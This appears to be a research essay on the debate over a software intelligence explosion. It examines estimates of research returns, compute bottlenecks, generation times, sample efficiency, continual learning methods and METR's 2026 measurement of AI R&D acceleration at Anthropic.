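With a first doubling of three months, ten doublings take ten months at $r = 2$ and 256 years at $r = 0.5$. So the range that Eth and Davidson consider reasonable includes both an explosion and a near standstill. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such estimates rest on weak data and on models that leave out important factors. It describes the evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but highly uncertain, and argues that targeted experiments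 would teach us more than further analysis of the past. That seems right, because the adjustments to $r$ are educated guesses and are larger than the gap between 1.4 and the dividing line at $r = 1$.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

The largest of these adjustments is for computing power. The chips available to researchers multiplied while they were making the progress that Epoch measured. If they needed those chips to find and test their ideas, extra AI researchers with no extra chips would achieve much less than the historical $r$ implies.

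Economists describe this kind of problem with a formula that combines two inputs. If $K$ is the computing power available for experiments and $L$ is research labour, the output of research is

$$Y = \left(aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $a$ is the weight given to computing power. The number $\rho$ determines how well one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. When $\sigma$ is 1 or more, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. When it is below 1, research hits a ceiling. Suppose the two inputs start out equal and have equal weight. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, an infinite number of researchers could only double the pace of research. With $\sigma$ at 0.8, they could make it 16 times as fast, which is plenty for a fast takeoff.

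In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure $\sigma$ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula and got very different results. Four companies over one decade are probably too little evidence to settle the question, especially because the companies tended to hire researchers and buy chips at the same time.

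Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new algorithm let a laptop train a model as good as GPT-3, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. In the formula, $K$ would grow along with $L$, and the ceiling would rise. Researchers can also learn about large systems from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And a huge supply of AI labour could check each experiment for bugs before it started, watch it constantly and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

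All this works well for experiments of a fixed size, but less well for experiments at the scale of the best current model. If a company always trains its best model on most of its chips, a full-scale test will always occupy most of them too, so more efficient software won't increase the number of such tests it can run per month. The disagreement is therefore about how often the results of small experiments fail to hold for large systems.

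Epoch AI suggests that much of the past improvement may have come from changes that help more at larger scale. Eth and Davidson accept that as chips multiplied, researchers may have been finding the easiest ideas at each new scale, and that a software explosion would offer no new scales. If half of the doublings in computer vision depended on reaching new scales, the true $r$ for a fixed stock of chips would be 0.7 instead of 1.4, and ten doublings would take 160 months instead of 14. More efficient training would let AI systems build larger models on the same chips, which might open up some new ideas, but nobody has shown how many.

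### Why the time per generation matters

Training a new model also takes time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about three months for a leading model, and consider this the main delay in the software feedback loop. Ord thinks such delays change what kind of growth is possible.

Many models of an intelligence explosion use an equation of the form

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}$$

(Ord writes the exponent $p$ as $r$, but it is a different quantity from the $r$ above. In the simple model, the two are related by $p = 2 - 1/r$.) When $p$ is 1, growth is exponential. When $p$ is even slightly above 1, $A$ reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The infinity means that the equation stops being true before that date.

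The equation also treats feedback as continuous, although real feedback comes in steps. Ord's example is a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to reach the microphone before it can be amplified again. Similarly, an AI system has to finish helping to build its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time for each loop the generation time.

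Let $T_n$ be the length of generation $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that $A$ reaches infinity in finite time only if both of these are true:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

For improvement to grow without limit in a finite time, the generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that time, and the improvements must add up without limit. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, described such a case in 1985. If AI took over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI would then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

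Bigger improvements can't make up for generations that don't get short enough. If every generation lasts at least a month, at most 24 fit into two years. Each adds a finite amount to $A$, so $A$ is still finite after two years, however large. If generations do shorten fast enough, the improvements can be tiny. For example, if the length of generation $n$ is proportional to $1/n^{1.01}$ and the improvement it brings is only $1/n$, $A$ still reaches infinity in finite time.

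Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops might take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the program that gives it its tools. But he expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model doesn't change.

#### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Between exponential growth and growth to infinity lies a class that Ord thinks modellers have neglected. The simplest member comes from

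$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A$$

Here the growth rate keeps rising, so $A$ overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite on every date. Only a narrow family of formulas behaves like this in a continuous equation, but when generations have a fixed length, it happens whenever doubling $A$ more than doubles the next improvement. Ord therefore considers it the normal form that explosive growth would take.

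Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on. It never becomes infinite, but it compounds to about 310 times its starting level after a year and passes a thousand times that level in the fourteenth month. A company with ordinary exponential growth would reach a thousandfold increase sooner if each generation took three months and was ten times as good as the last.

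Growth to infinity is thus a poor test of whether a takeoff would be fast. It is also a poor test of Eth and Davidson's reply about training time. They suggest that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain might cut the length of a run to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model better. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into eight months. Ord objects that the runs would stop getting shorter at some point. If they stop at one month, ten runs take 11.6 months instead of 7.5. This minimum rules out an infinite number of runs in a finite time, but it delays the end of the tenth run by only about four months.

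Davidson estimates that training time would make the transition from full automation to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long. Some improvements don't need a new training run. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that various improvements made after training each helped as much as using 5 to 30 times the computing power.

In Ord's picture of a takeoff, progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and growth speeds up. When generation times can't fall any further, growth settles into a much steeper exponential, and it later levels off as AI approaches some limit. Growth accelerates only in the second of these phases, but a takeoff could happen mostly during the steep exponential that follows. Ord warns that AI research that simply ran ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year.

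He also points out that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on what happens at every later level of $A$. Forecasting a fast takeoff is less difficult because it requires knowing the returns only over the next ten or twenty doublings, although researchers cannot yet measure even those well.

### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

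In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues that the burden of proof lies with people who predict an explosion, because they predict accelerating growth over a very long range, which is rare. He expects growth to fade as good ideas become harder to find, some part of the process becomes a bottleneck, and physical resources run short. He also argues that large increases in computing power often bring only modest gains in performance. In chess, for example, playing strength has grown roughly linearly while computing power has grown exponentially.

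The standard example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping it going took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

This is strong evidence that returns diminish, but the model with $r$ already assumes that they do, and an explosion depends on how quickly. Research effort grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, which makes $r$ about 5. So in the best-known case of ideas getting harder to find, returns were still far above the level an explosion requires. Eth and Davidson report values of 5 to 7 for the price of computing power, but note that these may be too high because practice and larger scale also made factories cheaper to run. Chip research also had growing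 equipment budgets, which a software explosion would not have, so this reply answers Thorstad's point about ideas better than his point about bottlenecks.

Ord answers the chess example by pointing out that chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. On the underlying measure of strength, which gives the odds of one player beating another, chess programs have improved exponentially. The choice of scale matters less for growth to infinity, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm.

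How long improvement lasts matters a good deal if the takeoff eventually ends. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate on which a thousandfold gain in effective compute is worth one jump between GPT models and a millionfold gain is worth two. Measured in these jumps, ability grows only with the logarithm of $A$, as Thorstad would expect. Whether one or two jumps beyond human researchers is a modest gain or a takeoff depends on how much each jump means in practice, which we can't learn from a growth model. Thorstad argues against the claim that growth would accelerate over dozens of doublings. His arguments make that claim doubtful, but they cast less doubt on the much smaller claim that software could improve a millionfold before it slowed.

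#### When each test takes time

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, develops the argument from bottlenecks with a simple model of research. A researcher picks the best available idea with probability $\beta$ and otherwise picks at random. If a share $s$ of the available ideas work, the chance that the next test succeeds is

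$$\beta + (1-\beta)s$$

If 1% of ideas work, a researcher with $\beta = 0.1$ succeeds in about 11% of tests, and a far more intelligent one with $\beta = 0.9$ succeeds in about 90%, so the more intelligent researcher gets results about eight times as fast. If half of all ideas work, the more intelligent researcher is only 1.7 times as fast, because even a poor judge of ideas wastes little time. Intelligence reduces the number of failed tests, but it doesn't shorten the successful ones. In Luuk's simulations, a researcher that always chose the best idea finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and in 902 when each test took 100.

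This is convincing for fields such as drug development, but the model is a weaker guide to AI research. It assumes a researcher who runs one test at a time, whereas a company can run many small tests at once, and a more intelligent researcher might also think of quicker ones. Luuk accepts that purely digital fields have much weaker bottlenecks. AI research is digital, but its largest tests still take months, so its bottlenecks are somewhere between those of drug development and those of purely digital fields.

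### How much room there is

Even the strongest returns must end, and Eth and Davidson expect $r$ to fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given stock of chips could run. Whether a takeoff is fast depends on how many doublings happen before then.

Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate how much more efficient AI software could become. They suppose that training the first AI at the level of top human experts takes about $10^{29}$ calculations. A human brain does something like $10^{24}$ calculations while a person learns, so software could become 100,000 times as efficient by matching the brain. They guess that it could improve by a further factor of ten million beyond that, with very wide uncertainty. The total is 12 orders of magnitude, which is about 40 doublings, or four jumps between GPT models.

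The first part of this range rests on an existing example, the brain, and is nearly enough for two jumps by itself. Matching the brain would take about 17 doublings. If the first doubling took three months, all 17 would take about two years at $r = 1.2$ and a little over four years at $r = 1$. On these figures, takeoff could be fast even if training stopped improving once it needed as little compute as human learning.

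Returns would probably weaken well before the limit, but takeoff could still be fast if they weakened gradually. Suppose the first doubling takes three months and each of the next four takes 89% as long as the one before. The next five each take as long as the fifth, and after that each takes 35% longer than the last. The first ten doublings would take about 21 months and multiply the level of software by about a thousand. The next five would take another 25 months.

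If software stalled early, hardware could continue the improvement. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better chip technology could add about six orders of magnitude, and that building more chips could add about five using energy available on Earth, or 14 using the Sun's whole output. Hardware improvement would start more slowly, because producing a new stock of chips takes many months and building a factory takes years. But they think improvement is more likely to accelerate if it includes hardware. Leaving aside regulation and conflict, they put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology and 90% with chip production as well.

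In one of their scenarios, a software explosion slows after a thousandfold improvement, then a hardware-driven explosion starts slowly and eventually becomes extremely fast. Another scenario has no software explosion. They consider a takeoff within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a model takes months.

### What these models assume about learning

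Learning improves in these models, but mostly in the sense that training takes less compute. Nearly all the evidence behind $r$ concerns this kind of efficiency. Davidson and colleagues also measure training efficiency, both in the 12 orders of magnitude they estimate for software and in their comparison with the brain. AI could close that gap with the brain without any gain in sample efficiency.

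The exception is Epoch's estimate of 1.6 for reinforcement learning, which concerns sample efficiency on Atari games. It suggests that sample efficiency can also respond well to research. But researchers can replay a video game as often as they like, and its score is unambiguous, so the estimate may not apply to work that lacks both advantages. Eth and Davidson give it less weight than the estimate for computer vision.

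If sample efficiency lagged behind, $A$ could keep doubling while some abilities hardly changed. Ord makes this point about effective compute, saying it isn't clear that even an unlimited amount would let current methods produce a system that did well in fields where no program can score the results. He also says that the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete, could go to infinity if AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. That AI might still lack continual learning, sample efficiency or creativity.

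A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post therefore wanted the debate to focus on the barriers to automating research, such as data efficiency, generalisation and continual learning, and on how fast AI is overcoming them. The formula for $r$ describes what happens once AI does all the research. If full automation requires AI that learns from fewer examples, the first three-month doubling can't begin until somebody has built such AI.

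## How efficiently AI systems learn now

If fully automating AI research requires AI that learns from fewer examples, it matters how far today's systems are behind people and how fast they are improving. Both are hard to measure because people and language models differ in what they start with and what they learn from.

### Counting words

*The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay by Patel, compares the number of words that people and models learn from. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, each a word or part of one.

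Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, which is at the high end of what the figures support. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. A millionfold difference would require 200 trillion. Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout trained on about 40 trillion, which is 200,000 times the figure for a person. The ratio is uncertain by more than a factor of ten, but even the lowest estimate is very large.

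Evolution may have given people a head start, since it shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years. Patel doubts that it could have supplied much knowledge. By his count the human genome takes up 3 gigabytes (under one gigabyte at two bits for each of its three billion letters), and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. A leading model's weights take up terabytes. The genome has room for a good learning method and a set of drives, but it is far too small to hold a trained network. If so, evolution mostly gave people a better way to learn, which AI systems seem to lack.

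Words are also a small part of what a child takes in. The eyes send the brain perhaps 12 million bits of distinct information per second, or about 300 terabytes over twelve years of waking life. By this measure, the child has had about 15 times as much data as a model trained on 40 trillion tokens of text. Patel and Byrnes both reply that people who grow up blind, or both blind and deaf, are about as intelligent as anyone else. This suggests that general intelligence doesn't depend on most of this visual data.

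Patel's best evidence comes from after a model's basic training, when it already knows a great deal. An educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning often attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, and has far more tasks to do. A lack of prior knowledge can't easily explain this difference.

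### What a larger network would save

The human brain has about 100 trillion connections between cells, while Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion weights. Larger networks need less data to reach a given level of performance, so AI might come to learn as efficiently as people just by using larger models. This can be tested with a formula that developers use to plan training runs.

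Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the formula in 2022, after training more than 400 language models of different sizes. People call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they built with its help. If $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens, the model's average error in predicting the next token is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

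Here $E$ is the error that would remain even with unlimited network size and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second and third terms are the extra error from limited network size and limited data, respectively.

The computation for a training run is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. With a fixed amount of computation, a model that is 1% larger must therefore train on about 1% less data. A model is compute-optimal when such a trade no longer lowers the error, which happens when

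$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At that point the size term is $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. If the model then became infinitely large, the size term would vanish, and the data term could grow by a factor of $1+\beta/\alpha$ without making the total error any worse. The amount of data could therefore shrink by a factor of

$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

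With the 2022 constants, $\alpha = 0.3392$ and $\beta = 0.2849$, this is about 8.5, so even an infinitely large network would still need more than a tenth of the data. Patel rounds the factor to ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. A network 20 times as large, which would match the brain's size on his figures, would reduce the data needed only about fourfold.

Correcting the constants changes little. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the original data and found that the 2022 fit was poor because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their values, 0.3478 and 0.3658, reduce the saving to about 7.1.

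A deeper problem is that the formula treats size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, showed that it goes wrong when a model is very large or very small for its data, and an infinitely large model is as extreme a case as there could be. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power $k$, which lets size and data interact. If $S$ is the size term and $T$ the data term, the error becomes

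$$L = E + (S + T)^{k}$$

On one collection of training runs, this cut the error in predicting the largest runs from about 5% to 0.7%. The expression for the saving stays the same, because $k$ applies to the whole sum. Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to two collections of runs, and the resulting constants give a saving of about 2.6 to 14 times.

Patel's calculation also starts from a compute-optimal model, but companies make leading models smaller than that and train them on more data, because small models are cheaper to run. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Jerry Han, puts this overtraining at up to 100 times the optimum. If that means 100 times as much data per weight, then by the refitted formula an infinitely large model would need about 160 times less data. Much of that saving would come from reversing the companies' choice to overtrain,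 and even with the lowest estimate of the gap, a factor of about 300 would remain. So Patel's conclusion still holds, though larger models could save more data than the tenfold he calculated.

### More from the same text

All these formulas describe models that see each piece of text about once and train in the usual way. Developers had little reason to train them differently while new text was plentiful. Repeating text up to four times already helps almost as much as new text would.

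Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how to train a model on only 200 million tokens, also Patel's figure for a person, with no limit on computation. The usual methods soon failed, because too much repetition or too large a network made the models fit their training text too closely and get worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

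Much of the remedy was a stronger penalty on large weights. Training normally includes such a penalty, like the term with the constant $c$ in AlphaZero's formula, but developers had rarely questioned its strength. For the largest models, the best penalty was about 30 times the standard one. With the stronger penalty, larger networks kept improving. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped further, probably because each learns different patterns from the same text.

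Kim and colleagues estimate that with unlimited computation, the combined method would do as well as standard training on 5.17 times as much data. This is an extrapolation, but some of the benefit is available with modest computation. When they trained one network to imitate a group of eight, it kept 83% of the group's advantage. In further training on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual one did with 73 billion. A more elaborate method from 2026, in which each network in a series learns partly from the one before, was about 13 times as data-efficient as standard training on 100 million tokens.

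Gains of this size from fairly simple changes suggest that researchers have given sample efficiency little attention. The gains are still small compared with the 50,000-fold gap, and a model trained on 200 million tokens is far less capable than an educated adult. They also require a lot of computation, so in a software intelligence explosion, AI researchers who saved data this way would have less computing power for other experiments.

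### Is most of the gap an unfair comparison?

Some people think that the gap between human and AI learning efficiency would mostly disappear in a fair comparison. On this view, a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours because she has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. An AI that starts with random weights has to learn all of this while it learns to drive.

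A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues shows how much such knowledge helps people. They took a simple video game with platforms, ladders and monsters, and redrew it so that players couldn't tell what anything was by looking at it. The underlying game didn't change, but people took more than 20 minutes to finish it, up from under two. Many players resorted to exploring almost at random and memorising what had worked. In a smaller version of the game, a reinforcement learning program did about as well without most of these visual clues as with them, since it had never relied on them.

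AI systems' ability to learn in context, using knowledge they already have, also supports this view. A model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. It can learn this way as quickly as a person does. Learning is inefficient when training has to change the weights.

#### Practice in imagination

A program can also learn more from its experience by building a world model, which predicts the result of each possible action. It can then practise on its own predictions. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 descendant of AlphaZero, learns such a model from the screen of an Atari game and uses it to search ahead before acting. It also revisits old experience as its model improves.

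After the equivalent of two hours of play, its median score across 26 games was 1.29 times the human benchmark, and it beat the benchmark on 15 of them. Most of those 15 games depend on quick reactions and award points often. In Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring much, it scored 100 points, while the human benchmark is nearly 70,000.

Byrnes doesn't think this kind of practice brings AI systems any closer to people in how efficiently they learn. Even if someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games of chess and could have simulated the other 40 million or so internally, he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. A person rehearsing a game in her head takes in little else at the time, so rehearsal uses up part of her limited lifetime and doesn't give her millions of extra games.

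He does accept that imagined practice is useful to someone with plenty of computing power and little data. AI companies would be in that position if they tried to extend AI from research to other jobs, so EfficientZero's two hours are the more relevant number for takeoff. But Atari games are easy to predict. Researchers haven't yet built a world model good enough to train an AI for the range of work that language models do, and Sutton and Javed's doubts about simulators apply to learned simulators too.

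Byrnes also argues against the claim that prior experience explains the gap. If it did, an existing general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in about 30 hours. This would be much easier than what the self-driving companies have done, so he infers that no existing algorithm can do this. A defender of the opposing view gave a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2, with a few additional techniques and about two years of varied driving, could drive as well as a person. It would need more than 1,000 times the memory of the computer in a Tesla. That requirement may well explain why nobody has tried it, but two years of driving is still far more than a teenager needs.

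#### One gap, two conclusions

Byrnes infers that somebody could discover a far better learning algorithm. He also guesses that such an algorithm could train a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card, based mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, sees the same gap as evidence that human-level AI isn't close, because nobody knows how to close it.

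As Byrnes has pointed out, these views are partly compatible, since both hold that present methods lack something fundamental. They disagree about how dangerous the situation is. A missing idea is reassuring if it will take many decades to find, but alarming if someone could find it next year and run it on existing computers. The size of the gap is little evidence of which is more likely.

A third position follows from the view that the gap mostly reflects an unfair comparison. If larger networks, world models and more repetition can close the gap, AI needs a great deal of computing power but no wholly new idea. Progress would then be more gradual than Byrnes fears and would come sooner than Bouchard expects.

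### Better learners or better lessons

The computation needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability has fallen quickly, which could be a sign that AI systems are becoming better learners. Estimates collected in Epoch AI's newsletter range from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold reduction a year. The newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

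Beren Millidge thinks the usual name for this, "algorithmic progress", is misleading. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, yet is far more capable. Llama 2 was trained on mostly random web pages, while Qwen3's training data included vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it chosen to resemble the tests that developers care about. Millidge compares the models to two children sitting an exam, one who has wandered in from the jungle and one whose parents have prepared her for it since birth. The second child will do much better even if both have the same aptitude.

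He suggested settling the matter with an experiment in which researchers would train old and new designs on old and new data, using the same amount of computation. Patel and Han made a very similar comparison. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public training recipe and one public dataset, trained small models with combinations of them, and scored the models on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it about 15-fold, only slightly more than changing the data alone.

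When a developer trains at the compute-optimal point, model size and data shrink together as computation falls, so a 3.7-fold saving in computation means the newer recipes needed roughly half as many examples. If sample efficiency kept doubling every six years, closing a 50,000-fold gap would take about a century. This is a very rough guide to the future, since Kim and colleagues more than doubled sample efficiency in a single project that aimed to improve it. But it does show that little of the recent progress came from better learning, at least at this scale.

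The small scale of these experiments may be misleading, though. Dwarkesh Podcast notes that much research on model design has gone into keeping very large training runs stable, a benefit that small experiments can't show. Careful filtering of training data probably also matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a different result by studying a period that began earlier. Previous work had estimated that training efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Together, the inventions they tested improved efficiency only 7.9-fold at the smallest scale. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older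 design that reads text one step at a time, grew as the models got larger.

Extrapolated to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues' results explain a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights. They did not test the effect of better datasets, but judged from other studies that it was probably no more than a threefold gain.

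The two results conflict less than they appear to, because transformers were already standard by 2019 and Patel and Han's comparison therefore leaves out the biggest change that Gundlach and colleagues found. Together, the results suggest that the field made one large improvement in how models learn, in 2017, and that much of the progress since has come from better data. A single new design can evidently improve learning more than years of refinement, which makes a software intelligence explosion more plausible. But the transformer's advantage was modest in small experiments, so AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might test its successor without noticing how good it was.

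### Making what a model learns last

In-context learning is fast but temporary, and training is lasting but slow. Work on continual learning tries to get the benefits of both.

#### Changing the weights

The most direct approach is to keep training the model as it works, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting. A network stores each piece of knowledge across many weights that it also uses for other things, so training it on something new can abruptly destroy what it learned before. Researchers discovered this in tiny networks over 35 years ago. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old examples with the new ones, but then every update takes more compute.

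Google researchers have tried new network designs. Titans, as described in Transformer, adds a small memory network to a large frozen one, and the small network adjusts its own weights whenever it predicts the input poorly. A later proposal, Nested Learning, gives one model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that new information doesn't have to overwrite old information. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the tests didn't measure whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Ali Behrouz, its lead researcher, doubted that Nested Learning was enough by itself. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought it probably just made the model forget a little less.

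Richard Sutton is much more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind a training method called continual backprop. Oak Lab, his company with Javed, has not yet achieved its goal of a mind with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a brain uses.

#### Adapters

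A cheaper method leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a large table of weights $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + sBA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller tables and $s$ sets the strength of the correction. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 17 million numbers. With $B$ eight columns wide and $A$ eight rows deep, the correction contains only about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. The small size protects what the model already knows, but it also limits how much new skill an adapter can add.

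Training an adapter normally takes many examples and some time. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to write the adapter directly. It reads a document $c$ once and puts out a correction $H(c)$ in less than a second. Its training aims to make these two sets of probabilities match for any question $x$ and answer $y$:

$$p_{\theta}(y \mid x, c) \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\theta + H(c)}(y \mid x)$$

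The left side shows the original model with the document in its input, and the right side shows the model with the adapter and no document. On SQuAD, a standard test of reading comprehension, the adapted model without the passage scored 82.5% as high as the original model with it. In a simpler test, the adapter had to store a four-digit number hidden in a long text. It worked almost perfectly for texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, although its training texts had been no longer than 256 tokens.

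This is impressive for such a quick method, and it comes close to turning in-context learning into lasting memory. But the adapter is trained to imitate what the model would do with the document in its input, so it preserves only the understanding the model already gets from a single reading. If Byrnes is right that a model ignorant of linear algebra couldn't master it from textbooks in its input, an adapter made from those textbooks wouldn't help. Charakorn and colleagues tested the recall and use of facts in documents, which is very different from building up a new skill over months.

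#### Notes and long inputs

Commercial systems mostly rely on simpler methods. They save notes or past conversations in a database, search it when something seems relevant, and add what they find to the model's input. These notes can last indefinitely, and people can read and correct them. Notes work well for facts and preferences, but much less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as playing the saxophone in Patel's example.

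A long enough input reduces the need for searching. By January 2026, several companies offered models that could take in one or two million tokens at once. Two million tokens is about what a person hears and reads in two months, assuming 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day. However, as the input grows, models tend to use information less reliably and need more memory. In Charakorn and colleagues' experiment, a small model needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to answer a question about a text of 128,000 tokens, but less than 0.05 gigabytes with an adapter.

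#### What deployed systems could do in 2026

Transformer reported in January 2026 that companies still froze the weights of their leading models before release. Claude could remember details about a user only by looking them up in stored records. Google let business customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA, which allows occasional small updates but doesn't let a model learn from each task as it works.

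The position had not changed fundamentally by the autumn. In the September debate that Patel hosted, Millidge still counted continual learning as unsolved. An advertisement in the same episode gave an example of what products could do. Patel's team used an assistant called Grok Bot to suggest edits to his interviews, and it could tailor them to his taste because it read a file of his preferences.

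Deployed systems could retain a great deal of information about a user or project and apply it within minutes. Lasting changes in their skills came mainly from developers collecting new data and training the next version. Bing Liu sets a much higher standard for human-level learning. A system would have to gather its own training data from its experience, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add new knowledge without losing what it already knew.

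## What the measured speed-up of AI research shows

By late 2026, people could judge from measurements as well as theory whether AI speeds up AI research. The measurements are easy to misread because people cite them for three different claims: that AI speeds up research, that the speed-up compounds because faster research produces AI that speeds up research further, and that AI systems are getting better at learning. AI could speed up research without any compounding, as a better microscope speeds up biology, and the speed-up could compound for a while even if AI systems learned no better than before.

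### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from mid-August to late October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, but did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models itself. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

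Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, its models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of METR's team concluded, partly from other evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

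The 1.9 estimate depends a good deal on assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Its confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. This is an example of a general problem, described in *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), that no scale of AI ability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many points a year, and a point may represent more or less progress than it used to.

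The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the later acceleration was smaller than it appears.

The large jump in scores in the spring of 2026 also had more ordinary possible explanations. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that Anthropic had been behind on the index and might just have caught up, or might have spent an unsustainable amount of computing power on one model, Mythos. Later data make these explanations less convincing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but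 the scores of unreleased models don't fit that pattern. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

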